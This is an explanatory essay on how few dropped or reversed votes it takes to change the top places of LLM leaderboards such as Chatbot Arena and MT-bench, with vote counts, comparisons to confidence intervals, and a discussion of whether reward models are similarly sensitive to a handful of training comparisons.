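Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes that would change a real leaderboard. Their main dataset has 57,477 votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Trying every possible pair of votes would take about 1.65 billion refits, or 52 years at one second each. They therefore adapted a shortcut that Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, had developed for checking results in economics:

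1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model with every vote at its normal weight.
2. Take one system inside the top group and one outside it, starting with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. Treat each vote's weight as a continuous number, and calculate how quickly the gap between the two scores changes as that weight falls.
4. Remove the votes that should shrink the gap most, assuming that their effects simply add up.
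5. Refit the model without those votes and check whether the two systems have changed places.

The approximation only selects the votes. The refit is exact, so any reversal it shows is real. The search can miss a smaller set because some votes matter a great deal together but look unimportant one at a time, so each count is an upper limit on the smallest number needed. Checking about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a laptop.

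The most influential votes tend to be upsets, because a vote changes the fitted scores more when it contradicts them. If the model gives a strong system a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a vote for the weak system has 19 times the influence of a vote for the strong one.

### How many votes it took

The table gives the results from the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference. The last column uses Arena's other ranking method, in which systems with overlapping confidence intervals share a place. Under this method, the top group counts as changed when any system joins or leaves it.

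| Ranking | Judges | Votes | Dropped to change first place | Share | Dropped to change the top group, using intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Visitors | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | Visitors | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
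| Search Arena (answers using web search) | Visitors | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench (80 set questions) | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% | 40 |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 92 |

Lower places were just as easy to change. On Chatbot Arena with human votes, it took 29 removals to change the top three, three to change the top five, and one to change the top ten or the top twenty. The vote that changed the top ten was a win for the tenth-placed system over the eleventh. Results in sport varied similarly, from 17 removals among 109,892 basketball games to 6 among 278 tennis matches.

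Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated the test on mostly the same data. They needed the same number of removals as Huang and colleagues for the experts' MT-bench votes (92) and Chatbot Arena's AI judges (9), but 5 instead of 2 for Chatbot Arena's human votes. If both fits are equivalent, the smaller number is the better guide, because finding one set of two votes that works shows that two are enough. For WebDev Arena they needed 179 removals, about ten times the 18 that Huang and colleagues needed. Huang and colleagues' own figures for WebDev Arena are also hard to reconcile, because a system that takes first place after 18 removals must also join the top group, yet they needed 160 removals to change that group.

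Reversing a vote does more than dropping it. In the example of 5,010 wins to 4,990, reversing 11 of the leader's wins puts the other model ahead. On Chatbot Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed which model ranked first by reversing three votes.

The full ranking was much more stable than first place. Dropping 30 Chatbot Arena votes, chosen to disturb the ranking as much as possible, lowered its agreement with the original order (Kendall's τ) from 1 to about 0.994. That means about 6 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 systems changed order. A handful of votes can therefore change the order of nearly tied systems, but it can't make a weak system rank among the strong ones.

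### Which votes mattered

The two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were both losses by one version of GPT-4 to much weaker systems. In one, a user had asked how to write Python classes that other people could install, and preferred an answer from Vicuna-13b that broke off mid-sentence. In the other, a student had asked for C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, much of which had little to do with C++. Without these two losses, GPT-4-0125-preview overtakes GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper contradicts itself about which version led originally, but removing a system's losses can only help it.)

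Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to predict which answer a typical user would prefer in both pairs, and each time the prediction was GPT-4's. They suggest treating such votes as outliers. These votes may well have been careless, but the ranking did not depend on those two users in particular. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the names of the two systems and the result, so any other loss by the same system to the same opponent would have had the same influence. Deleting upsets because they were surprising would also favour whichever system had suffered more of them.

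Every vote that the method removed from Chatbot Arena involved at least one of the two systems that changed places, and none was a tie. Ties have less influence partly because the site counts a clear win as two wins and a tie as one win for each side.

### Crowds, AI judges and experts

First place was harder to change in the AI judges' ranking than in people's on Chatbot Arena, but easier on MT-bench. On Chatbot Arena, it took removing 9 of the AI judges' votes, compared with 2 of the visitors' votes. On MT-bench, it took removing 40 of the AI judges' votes, compared with 92 of the experts' votes.

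MT-bench was the only AI leaderboard on which changing first place took more than 1% of the votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators, mostly graduate students, and its carefully designed questions may explain this. Expertise doesn't seem to be the main reason, because when AI judges replaced the human experts, changing first place still took 1.67% of the votes, far more than on any crowd-voted arena. MT-bench also ranks only six systems, so the leaders may have been further apart. Nobody has directly tested whether expert votes make a ranking more stable by having experts and a crowd judge the same answers and comparing how many votes it takes to change each ranking.

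The gap between the leaders affects how many votes are needed to change first place. When Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving Chatbot Arena's second-placed system, that number rose from 2 to 38. It rose to 63 when they also removed the third, fourth and fifth systems. Even 63 votes were only 0.1% of the total.

### Worst case and sampling error

A confidence interval describes how much a score would vary if a new random sample of people had voted. The vote-dropping test measures how much the result depends on a few of the votes actually cast. Dropping votes at random seldom has the worst-case effect, because it removes votes from both sides. If somebody dropped 21 of the 10,000 votes in the example at random, the leader would lose its lead only if all 21 were its own wins, and the chance of that is about one in two million.

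Huang and colleagues also ran 100 trials on each ranking, removing a random 1% of the votes each time. The leader stayed first in every trial for every ranking except Chatbot Arena with human votes, where it stayed first 77 times. Removing a random 1% of votes typically moves a score gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so a leader that lost first place in 23% of trials was probably ahead by less than that. An ordinary confidence interval would already have shown that the two versions of GPT-4 were tied. The headline figure of two votes is therefore less alarming than it sounds. The results for the other arenas are more informative because random removals never changed their leaders.

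The two measures also respond differently to more data:

| Votes | Result | Lead in standard errors | Leader's wins to drop | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51–49 | 0.2 | 3 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 5,010–4,990 | 0.2 | 21 | 0.21% |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000–499,000 | 2 | 2,001 | 0.20% |
| 100,000,000 | 50,100,000–49,900,000 | 20 | 200,001 | 0.20% |

With a hundred million votes, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the lead, but dropping 0.2% of the votes still reverses it. For two closely matched systems that meet only each other, the relationship is roughly

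share to drop = (lead in standard errors) / √(number of votes)

Once there are more than 40,000 votes, removing less than 1% of them can therefore reverse a lead of two standard errors, which most researchers would call significant. The test is strict on close scores however much data there is, but it can be too lenient with small samples. Neither a 51–49 lead nor a 5,010–4,990 lead is statistically significant, yet the first looks 14 times as robust when measured by the share of votes that must be removed to reverse it.

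Broderick and colleagues found the same problem in economics. In a study of small loans to about 16,500 Mexican households, the estimated effect on profits was −4.55 dollars a fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household made the estimate positive. Removing 15 raised it to 7.03 dollars with a standard error of 2.55, which would pass as a significant gain. They recommend more caution about applying results like this to a slightly different population, because a few missing or unusual cases could have changed the answer. They don't recommend discarding the results.

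Both checks are worth running on a leaderboard because a standard confidence interval assumes that votes are independent draws from the population of interest, whereas some visitors vote many times and choose their own questions. If next year's users differ slightly from this year's, a lead that depends on 0.2% of the votes may not last, even if its confidence interval is narrow. The test is less severe if the second system must lead by more than the margin of error, not merely lead. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that this took about 13 times as many changes on average.

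### Whether reward models are as sensitive

Each system on a leaderboard has its own score, based on hundreds or thousands of votes, while a reward model's scores all depend on shared parameters. So even if a few votes can change a leaderboard, a few comparisons may not be enough to decide what an AI system learns.

Sharing parameters could make a reward model more or less sensitive to a few comparisons. If thousands of comparisons show that people prefer correct code, removing a few of them barely affects the model's scores, even for a program nobody has judged. But if only five comparisons involve refusing a request politely, those five may determine how the model scores every polite refusal.

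*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) argues that when preferences are strong, small changes in the training data can greatly change what a Bradley–Terry model predicts for pairs it has not seen. For example, suppose answers A and C have each beaten answer B by 990 to 10, and nobody has compared A with C. The model gives A a 50% chance of beating C. Removing nine of A's ten losses, or 0.45% of the comparisons, raises that chance to 91%. This calculation gives each answer its own score, as a leaderboard does. The predictions of a network that learns from many other answers might change much less.

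No published study appears to have removed the few most influential comparisons from a reward model's training data, retrained the model and checked whether its preferences changed. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) comes closest. It trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of very short summaries, used a similar approximation to find the comparisons that most helped or harmed accuracy, and retrained the model without them. Removing the most harmful 10% raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Removing the most helpful 30% lowered accuracy to about 56%, or to chance when a simpler method was used to choose them.

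These removals involved hundreds or thousands of comparisons, and the researchers measured average accuracy. Reversing the ranking of two answers would hardly affect that average, but it could matter in training if the policy had begun to favour one of them. The two ways of choosing the most helpful comparisons also agreed little more often than chance, so approximations that work well for a leaderboard may be less reliable for a network.

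Random errors seem to do limited damage. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels, and the scaling trend the theory predicted still held, though a little less tightly. But leaderboards also withstand random removals of votes, so this result doesn't show how a reward model would respond to the worst case.

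The test is much harder to run on a neural network because retraining changes the scores even when no votes are removed. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard normally has one best fit, so any change after a refit comes from the missing votes. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), ten reward models trained under identical conditions typically differed by about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 20 and sometimes disagreed about which answer was better. A researcher has to train many times to separate the effect of a missing example from this variation. *LoRIF* (2026) describes 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of removing 50 examples, one at a time, from the training data of a small language model.

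(A different kind of instability is easier to demonstrate. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that rewording an input without changing its meaning can reverse a reward model's preference. That concerns the finished model's response to its input and says nothing about how many training comparisons support the preference.)

A developer could still run part of the leaderboard test by freezing everything except the reward model's last layer. The score is then a weighted sum of fixed features, and fitting those weights to comparisons is a logistic regression, which Huang and colleagues' method can handle. The developer could take two answers whose order matters, find the comparisons that most influence the gap between their scores, and refit without them. This would miss any effect the comparisons have on the features themselves, but it would take little compute. If ten comparisons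 out of 100,000 decided the order, an expert could spend an hour on each. The expert should also check the comparisons that most strongly push the gap the other way, because correcting mistakes on only one side would bias the result.
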